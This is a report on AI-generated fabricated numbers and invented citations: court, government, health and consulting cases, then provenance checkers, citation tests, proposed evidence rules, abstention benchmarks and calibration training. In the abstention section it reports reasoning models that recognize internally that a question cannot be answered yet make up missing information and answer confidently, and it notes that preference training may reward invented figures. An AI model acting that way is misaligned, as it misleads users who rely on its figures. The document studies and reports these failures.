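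value = $250,000 × (1 + r₁) × (1 + r₂) × …

Here r₁ is the fund's return in the first year, r₂ its return in the second, and so on. The ruling contains no such calculation, so it doesn't establish whether Copilot's sums were wrong, or whether Copilot had looked up the returns or made them up.

Ranson's assumptions affected the result much more than the variation between Copilot's answers did. He started his calculation at the end of 2004, but Schopf found that the trust had no authority over the house until January 2008. At a constant 8.65% a year, starting three years later lowers the final value by about $209,000, roughly 75 times the gap between Copilot's highest and lowest answers. A cross-check by a person or by software would repeat the error if it used the same start date.

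The court did not rely on Ranson's damages estimate, for which he had relied on Copilot. Judge Schopf had already found that Owen Weber failed to prove any breach of duty, so no damages calculation was needed. Schopf also rejected the estimate for reasons unrelated to AI, including its start date and its failure to account for the proceeds of the actual sale. The case is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot's number can decide a lawsuit.

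Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the court should hold a hearing on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Ranson had insisted that they do, but could not name a publication that supported him. In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that AI needs no special rule. He reasons that an expert who calculates returns in Excel probably has to hand over the spreadsheet, so one who asks a chatbot should have to hand over the question. This seems right, because the other side could not have checked Ranson's work without his inputs, whichever tool he had used.

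Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It answered "You bet" and added that experts should check anything critical. He took its replies as a sign that its developers recognize the need for human supervision. They may well recognize it, but the replies are weak evidence of that, because a model generates statements about its own reliability in the same way as any other text.

### A thousand contracts worth $34 million each

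In March 2025, a software engineer named Sahil Lavingia wrote a program to help the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decide which contracts to cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged.

The program used an OpenAI model first to extract details from each contract, including its total value, and then to classify the contract as "munchable" or not. "Munchable" was Lavingia's word for a contract that the VA could do without. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document.

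The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37.4 billion in total. Some were worth as little as $35,000, and for those the model's figure was more than 900 times too high. Sorting the list by value would have shown the same amount repeated many times, which is a reason for suspicion even without knowing the true values.

The repetition resembles the stock figures in Li and Liu's experiment. But when ProPublica examined the instructions to the model, it found that some of the errors were misreadings rather than fabrications. In some cases, the program had given the model an outdated version of the contract. In others, the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. Neither cause explains why a single amount appeared 1,100 times, so some of the values may have been invented.

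The program didn't need a language model for this step at all, because public databases such as USASpending already list what contracts are worth.

It is harder to tell how the wrong values affected decisions. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the VA had canceled. One covered maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another covered analysis of blood samples for a research project. But the model mostly gave reasons other than money for flagging a contract. Nearly all of them mentioned "direct patient care", and in a third of cases the model wrote that VA staff could do the work themselves. The instructions also raised the question of whether prices were reasonable, so an inflated value could have counted against a contract, but no published example shows that it did.

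Lavingia acknowledged the errors but said that VA staff later corrected them and that no contract ended without human review. The VA described several rounds of review, though these may not always have been thorough. Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that the cost-cutting team wanted to cancel, and an internal email limited each defense to 255 characters.

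For one contract, the model wrote "not found" in every field, which is better than inventing a value, but still flagged the contract as munchable. It treated the contract as administrative or related support, when it was for maintaining ceiling lifts that employees use to reposition patients.

The public learned about the program because a source gave ProPublica the code. The journalism network GIJN notes that the government had not disclosed the role of AI in choosing contracts to cut. ProPublica reported that two senators then asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. It also reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 canceled contracts, dozens more than appeared on the VA's own lists. Without a reliable list, outsiders can't work out how many of the program's recommendations the VA followed.

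### Normal ranges for a liver test

A patient with a blood test result may search online for the normal range. In early 2025, the British Liver Trust (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave misleading answers to the question "What is the normal range for liver blood tests". The trust's chief executive, Pamela Healy, said that the ranges in the summaries could "vary drastically" from what is normal.

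Liver disease often has no symptoms until a late stage, so a wrong range can harm people by reassuring them. Suppose a laboratory treats anything above 40 units of an enzyme as high, but the summary gives 60 as the upper limit. A patient with a result of 50 would conclude that she was healthy and might skip her follow-up appointment.

A genuine range can also mislead in this way. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service says the normal range for ALP, one of the substances measured in a liver test, depends on the laboratory's method, and advises checking the local laboratory's range. A summary could therefore copy a genuine range from one hospital and still be wrong for a patient whose sample went to another. The British Liver Trust does not trace Google's misleading numbers to their origin, so they may have been real ranges taken out of context rather than fabricated.

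Google changed its summaries for liver tests after the complaints. Healy welcomed the change but said that rewording the question could still produce a misleading answer. In November 2026, the charity, now called Liver UK (2026), joined others in an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI-generated health information and monitoring of its effects on patients.

The charity's account reports that people saw the figures and explains how they could plausibly cause harm, but it identifies no patient who was harmed. The lack of an identified case is only slightly reassuring. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that someone falsely reassured by a chatbot may never connect it with their delayed diagnosis.

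A 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment and could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not check what it had told him. His mistake concerned a substance rather than a number, but they would have had the same difficulty tracing an invented figure if it had led him to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

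### Consulting reports with invented references

The best-known business cases involve reports by Deloitte, KPMG and EY, three of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. News coverage mentions invented references, false claims and "fake statistics". The invented references are well documented, but there is much less evidence of invented statistics.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte almost $1.6 million for a 526-page plan for staffing its health service. In November 2025, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported that at least four of the plan's references did not exist or appeared not to. Reporters had contacted researchers whom the plan named as authors. The plan credited one of them, Martha MacLeod, with co-writing a paper on the cost-effectiveness of a program to retain rural nurses. She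 replied that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

Fortune (2025) describes the made-up papers as a basis for conclusions in "cost-effectiveness analyses", but the passages that The Independent quotes contain no calculations or figures. Deloitte wrote that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones, and that local recruitment is typically "the most cost-effective strategy". Both statements compare costs without giving amounts, so at most they are what Li and Liu count as fabrication without digits. The claims may be true, but the made-up references are not evidence for them.

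Deloitte admitted using AI "to support a small number of research citations" and said that correcting them would not affect its findings. But if a conclusion stays the same when its only cited evidence is removed, readers need to know what it was based on. Chris Bruce, a resident who complained to the province's accounting regulator, made a similar point when he called it "a very backwards way to do research". The Independent's *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* describes the investigation the regulator then opened. The province paid for the plan, but neither article identifies a staffing decision that depended on the false references.

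KPMG's October 2025 report covered companies that use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the report's 45 references and judged only five to be accurate. Another 28 pointed to real sources but had altered titles or other false details, and the remaining 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero benefits from finding such references because it sells software that detects them, but its article lists every reference with the closest match, which lets readers check its verdicts.

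The more serious errors were in the text. For example, KPMG claimed that a Japanese railway company was using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the 2019 press release it seemed to cite did not mention AI. The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* reports that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed KPMG's claims about them. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

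GPTZero questions one prominent statistic in the report, that 55% of chief executives ranked AI "as their top investment priority". KPMG attributed it to its own research, but the figures in its survey of chief executives were 71% for 2025 and 64% for 2024. GPTZero says there may be a plausible explanation, and the wording suggests one. The survey counted executives who called AI "a top investment priority", and more people will agree that something is a top priority than that it is *the* top priority, so the 55% and the survey figures could both be right. The report's figure for the number of people using the medical booking service Doctolib appeared to be about three years old, which would make it outdated rather than invented.

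EY Canada's report on fraud in loyalty programs, such as airline miles and store points, contains the closest thing to an invented statistic. Its summary valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and stated that 30% to 50% of them go unused, which would be $60 billion to $100 billion. A few pages later, the report valued the unused points alone at $200 billion. At the summary's unused share, all the points together would then be worth $400 billion to $667 billion.

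Each version cited a different source, one an article in Forbes and the other a report by McKinsey, and GPTZero found that neither existed. But the $200 billion figure was older than EY's report. A real Forbes article from 2020 had referred to a "$200 billion loyalty economy". A post on Financial IT's website, published six months before EY's report, had put unused points at more than $200 billion and cited the same nonexistent McKinsey report. EY's writers, or the AI they used, probably copied the post's claim along with its false reference. Nobody has shown who first put unused points at $200 billion, or whether anyone measured them.

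Two other figures in the report had real origins. EY wrote that 72% of loyalty programs had experienced theft or fraud, and attributed the figure to different companies on two pages. GPTZero traced it to what appears to be a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. EY also wrote that attacks had risen by 89% "since 2019", but a later page gave the same increase for the single year from 2018 to 2019. An index by the fraud-prevention company Forter partly confirms the single-year figure. Showing the source and year of each figure would have solved both problems, because readers would have known how much weight to give them in 2025.

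EY withdrew the report after GPTZero's investigation and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published, according to Information Age. By then, an article citing it had appeared in more than 60 Australian newspapers, and ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity had used it to answer questions about loyalty fraud. KPMG's 55% had also reached the trade press. The reports' claims spread, but nobody has documented a company that changed its budget or strategy because of them. The experiment with executives forecasting Nvidia's share price is better evidence of influence on business judgment, because it measured how far the forecasts moved.

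### Why the known cases give no rate

In most of these cases, a better source was easy to find. The fund's returns would have shown whether Ranson's calculation was right, a public database listed the VA's contracts, and a patient's own laboratory could have supplied the right range. A search for the titles in Deloitte's or EY's references would have found nothing, which would have been a warning. The people who used the AI's output either didn't look or left the checking to someone later in the process.

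The errors came to light because someone else had a reason and the means to check. Ranson had to answer questions under oath. ProPublica had a source with access to the code, the British Liver Trust knew what liver results should look like, and MacLeod knew which papers she had written. Most invented numbers are never checked by someone like this. The founder's spreadsheet is private, and GPTZero notes that EY's figures may also have circulated in client briefings and internal presentations, which outsiders can't inspect.

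Invented references are also much easier to catch than invented statistics. Anyone can search for a paper's title, and if the paper doesn't exist, the error is hard to dispute. A reader who sees a plausible percentage without a reference has nothing to search for. This may be why the known cases include many invented references and few invented statistics, even if invented statistics are common.

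A simple formula shows why counting cases can't reveal how common the problem is:

known cases = N × f × d

N is the number of documents written with AI, f is the share of them that contain a fabricated figure, and d is the chance that someone finds the figure and makes it public. Suppose N is 100,000. Ten cases would become known if 1% of the documents contained a fabricated figure and 1% of those came to light, or if 0.02% contained one and half of those came to light. The same number of known cases is therefore consistent with values of f that differ by a factor of 50, and in practice N is unknown too.

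Surveys that ask people whether they have noticed errors don't measure how common those errors are. The British Liver Trust cites one in which 49% of the members of the Patient Information Forum, a British network of organizations that produce health information, had seen inaccurate or misleading AI Overviews on their own subject. An organization that saw one bad summary in a thousand would count the same as one that saw hundreds. GPTZero's investigations have a similar limitation. It automatically scans public reports from large consulting firms but publishes its findings one report at a time, so readers can't tell how many reports it scanned without finding problems.

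For health advice, DeVerna and colleagues propose giving users a right to their own AI conversations and collecting reports of harm, as regulators already do for drugs. That would reveal more cases, but estimating how common fabricated figures are also requires checking documents that nobody has complained about. Researchers could draw 300 consulting reports at random and trace every figure in them to a source or a calculation. If they found no fabricated figures, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such reports contain one. At a rate of 1%, the chance that all 300 reports would be clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

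## Tying each figure to a source or a calculation

Few readers will trace every number in a document to its source, so several research groups have built software that records where each figure came from and checks it before anyone reads the text. Courts are considering whether to require similar checks for evidence produced by AI.

### A checker between the model and the reader

A model can retrieve the right figure and still write a different one. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, designed Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN) so that the model doesn't decide which figures look trustworthy. It works in four steps:

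1. The model requests data from a database, which returns *claims*. Each claim is a record with an identifier, an indicator (such as economic growth), a country, a year, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes its answer and puts each figure inside a tag with the identifier of the claim it rests on.
3. A separate program looks up the claim and compares its value with the figure, using a rule that the developer has chosen.
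4. The screen shows a mark and the source next to figures that pass, and a warning next to figures that fail. A figure without a tag gets no mark.

The checking program adds the mark, so a model can't produce one by writing "verified" after a number. The program is ordinary code that gives the same result every time.

The strictest rule accepts only an exact match. Another accepts figures that agree after rounding, and a third accepts different ways of writing the same number, such as 5.7 thousand for 5,700. The fourth allows a margin of error, but only if the text includes a word like "about".

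### Is 6% a correct answer when the data say 5.7%?

Suppose the model in Solatorio's example of Philippine economic growth tags the right claim, 5.7%, but writes 6%. If the rule requires an exact match, the reader sees a warning. If the rule rounds to the nearest whole number, both figures become 6, and the reader sees the mark. A rule that allows a margin of half a percentage point only for figures worded as approximate would accept "about 6%" but not "6%".

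The rounding rule is looser than it looks. Solatorio defines it as

round(figure in the answer) = round(figure in the data)

Because the rule rounds both the stored value and the answer, an answer of 6.4% also becomes 6 and passes. An answer of "6.0%" passes too, even though the data contradict its decimal. A better rule would round only the stored value and require the answer to match the result digit for digit.

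The exact rule, by contrast, flags correctly rounded figures. The World Bank's database stores the growth rate as 5.69201612823412. In Solatorio's demonstration the model wrote 5.69%, and the checker flagged it. To pass, the model would have had to write all 14 decimals, though no one can measure an economy anywhere near that precisely.

The dog-food founder's 73.4% would appear without a mark, since no database contains her retention rate. Her own estimate of 36% would also appear without one, because she got it by multiplying published figures and PCN doesn't yet cover calculated values. A missing mark therefore doesn't mean a figure is fabricated. Solatorio reports only early experiments on how reliably models add the tags, and leaves the marks' effect on readers to future research.

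### What Google's DataGemma could and couldn't answer

Google had tested a related idea in 2024 with a set of models called DataGemma. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried two methods of connecting Google's Gemma models to Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion data points from sources such as the United Nations and national census bureaus.

In *retrieval interleaved generation*, the model writes an answer with its own figures and adds a question next to each one, such as "How many car thefts were there in Palo Alto?" Software turns the question into a database search and shows the result beside the model's figure. In *retrieval augmented generation*, the search comes first. One model breaks the user's question into simpler ones, software fetches the matching tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, answers with the tables in its prompt.

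The team tested both methods on 101 of its own questions. With the first method, Data Commons returned 114 figures for the larger Gemma model. Of these, 58.8% were right, compared with 16.7% of the model's own figures. For the smaller model, with 366 figures, the shares were 57.7% and 4.9%. In roughly 30% of cases, both figures were wrong. The Data Commons figures were real statistics, but they often didn't quite match the question, sometimes because the database lacked the exact data.

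With the second method, about 99% of the statistics in the answers were accurate. The team checked them against the tables that the software had retrieved, so the 99% mainly measures how accurately the model copied figures. Only 24% to 29% of the questions got an answer with figures from the database. For the rest, the model had usually sent the database the wrong queries or the data didn't exist. Without the database, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave statistics in 9% of its answers, and 39% of those were accurate.

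Gemini also drew wrong conclusions from correct figures. When the larger Gemma model wrote the database questions, 19.5% of Gemini's 123 conclusions were incorrect, and another 4.1% went beyond the data. For example, an answer might treat a median age of 35 as a sign of many young professionals and families.

People who compared the answers preferred the first method's to the original model's in 62% of cases for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect this was partly because people like answers with statistics and the training had made the models include more statistics. If so, developers who train models on people's preferences could end up rewarding invented figures.

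DataGemma's accuracy rates are out of date, but the problem of coverage remains. A database can only supply figures that somebody has collected.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Instead of predicting the digits of a result, a model can write a short program, have a computer run it and copy the output. For the founder's estimate of how many customers remain after the fifth renewal, one line is enough:

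0.759 * 0.729 * 0.834 * 0.876 * 0.899

The program returns 0.3634 every time it runs on the same inputs. A model that predicted the digits might also produce the right number, but the founder would have no record of how. With the program, she can see the five inputs, replace one with a figure from her own shop and run it again.

Running code removes most arithmetic mistakes, but the inputs may still be wrong, the formula may not fit the question, and the model may miscopy the result. *DataSTORM* (2026) provides some evidence on the last two problems. It describes a system that writes reports by running SQL queries on large databases. One of the system's developers checked 50 figures from 18 reports. The query was right for 94% of the figures and clearly wrong for none, but 10% of the figures did not match the table that the query had returned. So the clear errors arose when the model turned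 correct results into sentences. With a sample of 50, the true rate of such errors could be from about 4% to 21%.

PCN is meant to catch this kind of error, and a later system does something similar. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI that does research and writes it up. The model must tag each figure with its evidence, such as a line in an experiment log. A checker then looks for the number within three lines of that place, treating 0.36 and 36% as the same. If the model tags a claim as unsourced, the system deletes it, while PCN would display it without a mark. Deletion protects readers who ignore marks, but it also removes true statements that the model failed to tag.

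### The right number in the wrong place

Finding a number in a source file doesn't prove that it supports the claim it appears in. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found 53 claims whose figures lacked support. In 47 of them, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In the other six, the number was missing from the files. After an adjustment for how the researchers had chosen the claims, misplaced numbers accounted for 81% of the unsupported claims.

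A checker that searched the files for each number would have passed all 47. These agents had many real results to mix up, though, so the split is weak evidence about a chatbot that answers with no data.

*Nomad* (2026) uses a finer test that separates numbers found in the nearest cited source from those found only in a source cited elsewhere in the report. But an invented number can match a source by accident. If a cited page contains 30 different whole percentages, an invented whole percentage between 1 and 100 has about a 30% chance of matching one of them.

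PCN is stricter because each tag points to a single record, but the checker compares only the number, not the words around it. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, although the World Bank had published that figure as an actual result. If the model had called 5.69% the unemployment rate, the number could still have received a mark, and only a reader who opened the source details would have noticed.

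Provenance also can't show that a source is sound. StateGlobe's invented statistics would pass all of PCN's rules if someone loaded them into a database. Provenance can't show that a dataset fits the question, either. Recharge's 44% could receive a mark, but the founder would still have to judge whether established pet brands are a good guide to her new shop. Similarly, confirming that a report contains a forecast doesn't show that the forecast is any good.

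Solatorio acknowledges that PCN guarantees only that a figure matches a chosen source, and warns that users may take the marks as proof that the whole answer is right.

### Links that don't support the claim

Most chatbots offer weaker provenance, a link after a sentence. Nothing ensures that the linked page contains the figure, and tests suggest that it often doesn't support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which read many web pages and write a long report. Between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system.

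Other tests have given higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. In another, based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different questions and standards, so they don't show which product is best or whether citations have improved.

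They also covered claims of every kind, so the rate for numbers alone could be higher or lower. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) sets out a way to measure that rate in investment reports. It sorts claims into numeric and descriptive ones, and counts claims that are missing from the cited page separately from claims that nobody can verify.

More research by the model may not help. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that when AI tools searched more deeply, their cited claims became less factually accurate, while more superficial measures of citation quality stayed about the same. A reader who checked only that a link worked and led to a relevant page would probably miss the decline.

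### Who opens the links

A citation protects readers only if some of them check it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The answers included working links, and a button next to the chatbot opened a Google search. Participants agreed to install a browser extension that recorded which pages they visited.

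On all six questions, 82 people visited at least one page that was not an AI tool, while 63 never did. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of those visits, so hardly anyone saw whether the cited page supported the answer. Searching separately may still be wise, since it can turn up a source that disagrees.

People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but those who generally trusted chatbots more checked less. People who visited more ordinary web pages did not give more accurate answers, although those who consulted other AI tools did. Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which web sources conflict or mislead, so a search may help more with ordinary questions.

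People probably check less in daily life than these participants, who earned a small reward for accuracy, knew the extension was recording them and had a search button in front of them. Only one question had a numerical answer, the year a country first recognized internet access as a basic right, so the experiment can't show whether people check figures more often than other facts.

### What courts may ask of an AI's figure

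Courts can require parties to show where their evidence came from and exclude it if they don't. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their opinions rest on sufficient data and reliable methods, including when they rely on AI. The rule doesn't clearly apply if no expert testifies. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). A shop owner might similarly testify that ChatGPT estimated her lost profits at $200,000.

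A proposed Rule 707, which is not in force, would close this gap by applying the standards of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert. The committee responsible for the rules of evidence published a draft for comment in August 2025, and its chair reports that the responses were mixed (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said such evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

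In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule but did not recommend adopting it. Under the new draft, anyone offering an AI's output would have to give the other side notice and show that the output rests on sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. Showing this would ordinarily require an expert who can explain the system. In exceptional cases, a judge could instead accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

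The draft's notes also tell judges to consider whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. Copilot's output in the Weber case would have done badly on that point, because the same question produced three different sums.

The committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

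The Canadian province of Ontario is drafting rules that would let courts require more detail. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a court could require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to provide evidence that the output is valid and reliable. The committee's chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, says the prompts matter because asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues produces a different result from asking about the worker's *lack* of productivity. The same would apply to a damages estimate if the prompt contained the sum the client hoped for.

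Prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft would not force anyone to disclose them. But Lauwers says judges may refuse to admit the evidence without them. Lawyers were still waiting for the revised text in early November 2026.

Judges would enforce all of these rules by excluding evidence, so the rules would affect only figures that reach a court. The drafts have had no chance to reduce the number of unsupported figures, and nobody appears to have measured whether existing requirements, such as the Weber ruling's duty to disclose AI evidence, have done so.

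### Contracts and statistical offices

A client can use the contract for a report to require information about where its figures came from. The simplest requirement is that the consultants disclose their use of AI, but disclosure does little to show whether a particular figure is supported. Deloitte said that AI had supported a "small number" of citations, but Newfoundland and Labrador could not tell from this which conclusions to doubt. A figure can also lack support when no AI was involved.

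A stricter contract would require a list giving the source and page, or the calculation, for every figure. The client could enforce this by checking a random sample before paying. If 10% of the figures had no real source, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). No study seems to have tested whether either kind of clause works.

Statistical offices could publish data in a form that software can check. Solatorio suggests that they also publish a matching rule for each dataset. A drug dose might have to match exactly, while economic growth could be rounded to one decimal. The one-decimal rule would have accepted 5.7% in the Philippine example and rejected 6%. But an office that supplies checkable figures takes on some responsibility for how other people's software presents them, and Solatorio expects some offices to hesitate for fear of liability.

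## Refusing a figure, giving a range, or warning the reader

When a chatbot has no support for a figure, such as the dog-food founder's exact retention rate, it can withhold the number, give a range, hedge with a word like "possibly", or add a warning. Researchers have tested all of these options, mostly on questions that do have an answer.

### How often models decline to answer

A refusal leaves the reader with no number to anchor on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models refuse when they should, using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. A typical question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A reply counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

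Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones, and models trained to reason step by step were worse. In two comparisons, reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24%. These models often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even after expressing doubt in their reasoning steps. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also describes reasoning models that recognize internally that a problem can't be solved but still don't abstain.

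The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested newer ones on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question had an option to abstain and appeared in two versions. One version included the right answer, while the other replaced it with another wrong answer, so abstaining was the only correct response. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and is approximate.

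| Model | Abstained, right answer listed | Abstained, right answer removed | Accuracy when it answered, right answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
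| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained often. When the right answer was available, it chose that answer for about 34% of the questions and a wrong one for only 3%. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra answered every question, getting 52% right and 48% wrong. But a model that abstains often isn't always more accurate when it does answer. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on almost half the questions, and its remaining answers were no more accurate than those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rarely abstained.

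When the right answer was removed, Astra should have abstained on every question it had previously answered correctly. Its abstention rate rose by only 11 points, so it must have switched to a wrong option on most of them. Wilcox and colleagues used AI models to write and check the questions, without expert review, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible. Chatbots in ordinary conversations also have no abstain option.

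Another benchmark suggests that models have improved quickly. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the best model scored 4.8 on 6,000 factual questions, and only three scored above zero. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. On that version, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first at 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 third at 46.

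The published rates imply that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gave no full answer to the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right but 22% wrong. Carbon is the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one, as is probably the case with an invented retention rate in a loan application.

Developers also give their models written guidance. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and a confident wrong answer last. It also tells models to express doubt in ordinary language and to use percentages only if asked. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and not convey more or less confidence than it has.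 Such guidance doesn't fully determine how a model behaves, since OpenAI made both the model that abstained most in the Arctic test and the one that abstained least.

### Training that rewards honest confidence

A scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers can make abstaining worthwhile. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to answer every question and state an accurate confidence. The usual reward in such training is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They subtracted a Brier score:

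reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81, and the same answer at 10% gets −0.01. The usual reward would be 0 for both.

A model might seem able to exploit this rule by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. That earns exactly 0. If the model instead gives an answer with a chance p of being right and states p as its confidence, its average reward is

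p − p(1 − p) = p²

This is above 0 for any answer that might be right, and it grows with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer.

Some other scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would on average lose 0.69 points and gain only 0.5 for correctness, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions about sets of paragraphs, sometimes with the relevant paragraphs removed. With the usual reward, the model got 63.0% right and had an expected calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right and the error was 0.03. On six other sets of questions not covered in training, the error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.21 with the new one. The new reward therefore improved calibration on unfamiliar questions,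 but the model's stated confidence was still off by about 21 points.

A model trained this way might tell the founder "73.4%, confidence 2%". That is more honest than 73.4% alone, but she has still seen the number. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes training that rewards models for refusing and for correctly identifying the missing information. A model that refused well would tell her that the rate depends on customers she doesn't have yet, and that she could calculate it from sign-up and cancellation dates from her first six months.

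### What refusing everything would cost

If the model refuses to give a figure, the founder will probably type her own guess into the spreadsheet, and it may be worse than the model's. The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues provides some evidence of this, since people whose assistant had instructions not to give forecasts made larger errors than people who used the deliberately poor assistant. The assistant with those instructions was also a weaker model, so refusal may not explain the whole difference.

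The earlier table of advisers shows why a model should refuse selectively. Suppose the founder's own guesses have a mean squared error of 100 and she always moves halfway toward the chatbot's figure. The chatbot is typically off by 5 points on half of her questions and by 30 on the other half. If it always gives a figure, her mean squared error is about 31 on the first half and 250 on the second, which averages to about 141. If it always refuses, her error stays at 100. If it refuses only on the second half, her error averages about 66.

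Refusing to give any figures would also discard good probabilities. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined 888,328 forecasts from a tournament about world politics. They found that rounding the percentages into broad categories that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, consistently made the forecasts less accurate.

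The Brier score shows what rounding can cost. If an event has a true chance p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecast's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of the event's own uncertainty, which no forecaster can avoid, and a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the true one. Suppose a forecaster gives 58% to one event and 72% to another, and an editor changes both to 65%. If 58% and 72% were the true chances, the change raises each expected score by 0.07², or 0.0049. If both events really had a 65% chance and the forecaster's digits were noise, the change lowers each expected score by the same amount.

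The digits in an estimate are worth keeping only if they carry information, which a record of past estimates scored against outcomes can show. Friedman and colleagues had such a record, because the forecasting tournament they studied compared forecasters' probabilities with what happened. A chat reply usually has no record like this behind it, so their result doesn't justify keeping its digits.

### Words in place of numbers

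A model without a record could use words such as "possible" or "likely", but readers interpret these very differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If the founder and her business partner agree that it is "possible" to break even in the first year, one may mean a 20% chance and the other 80%, and they could sign a lease without noticing that they disagree.

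The meaning also depends on the event. People take "possible" to mean a higher chance when a doctor warns of deafness than of insomnia, even if both are equally common. People making estimates tend to prefer words, while those receiving them prefer numbers. In medicine and intelligence work, where misunderstandings can do harm, both groups tend to prefer numbers.

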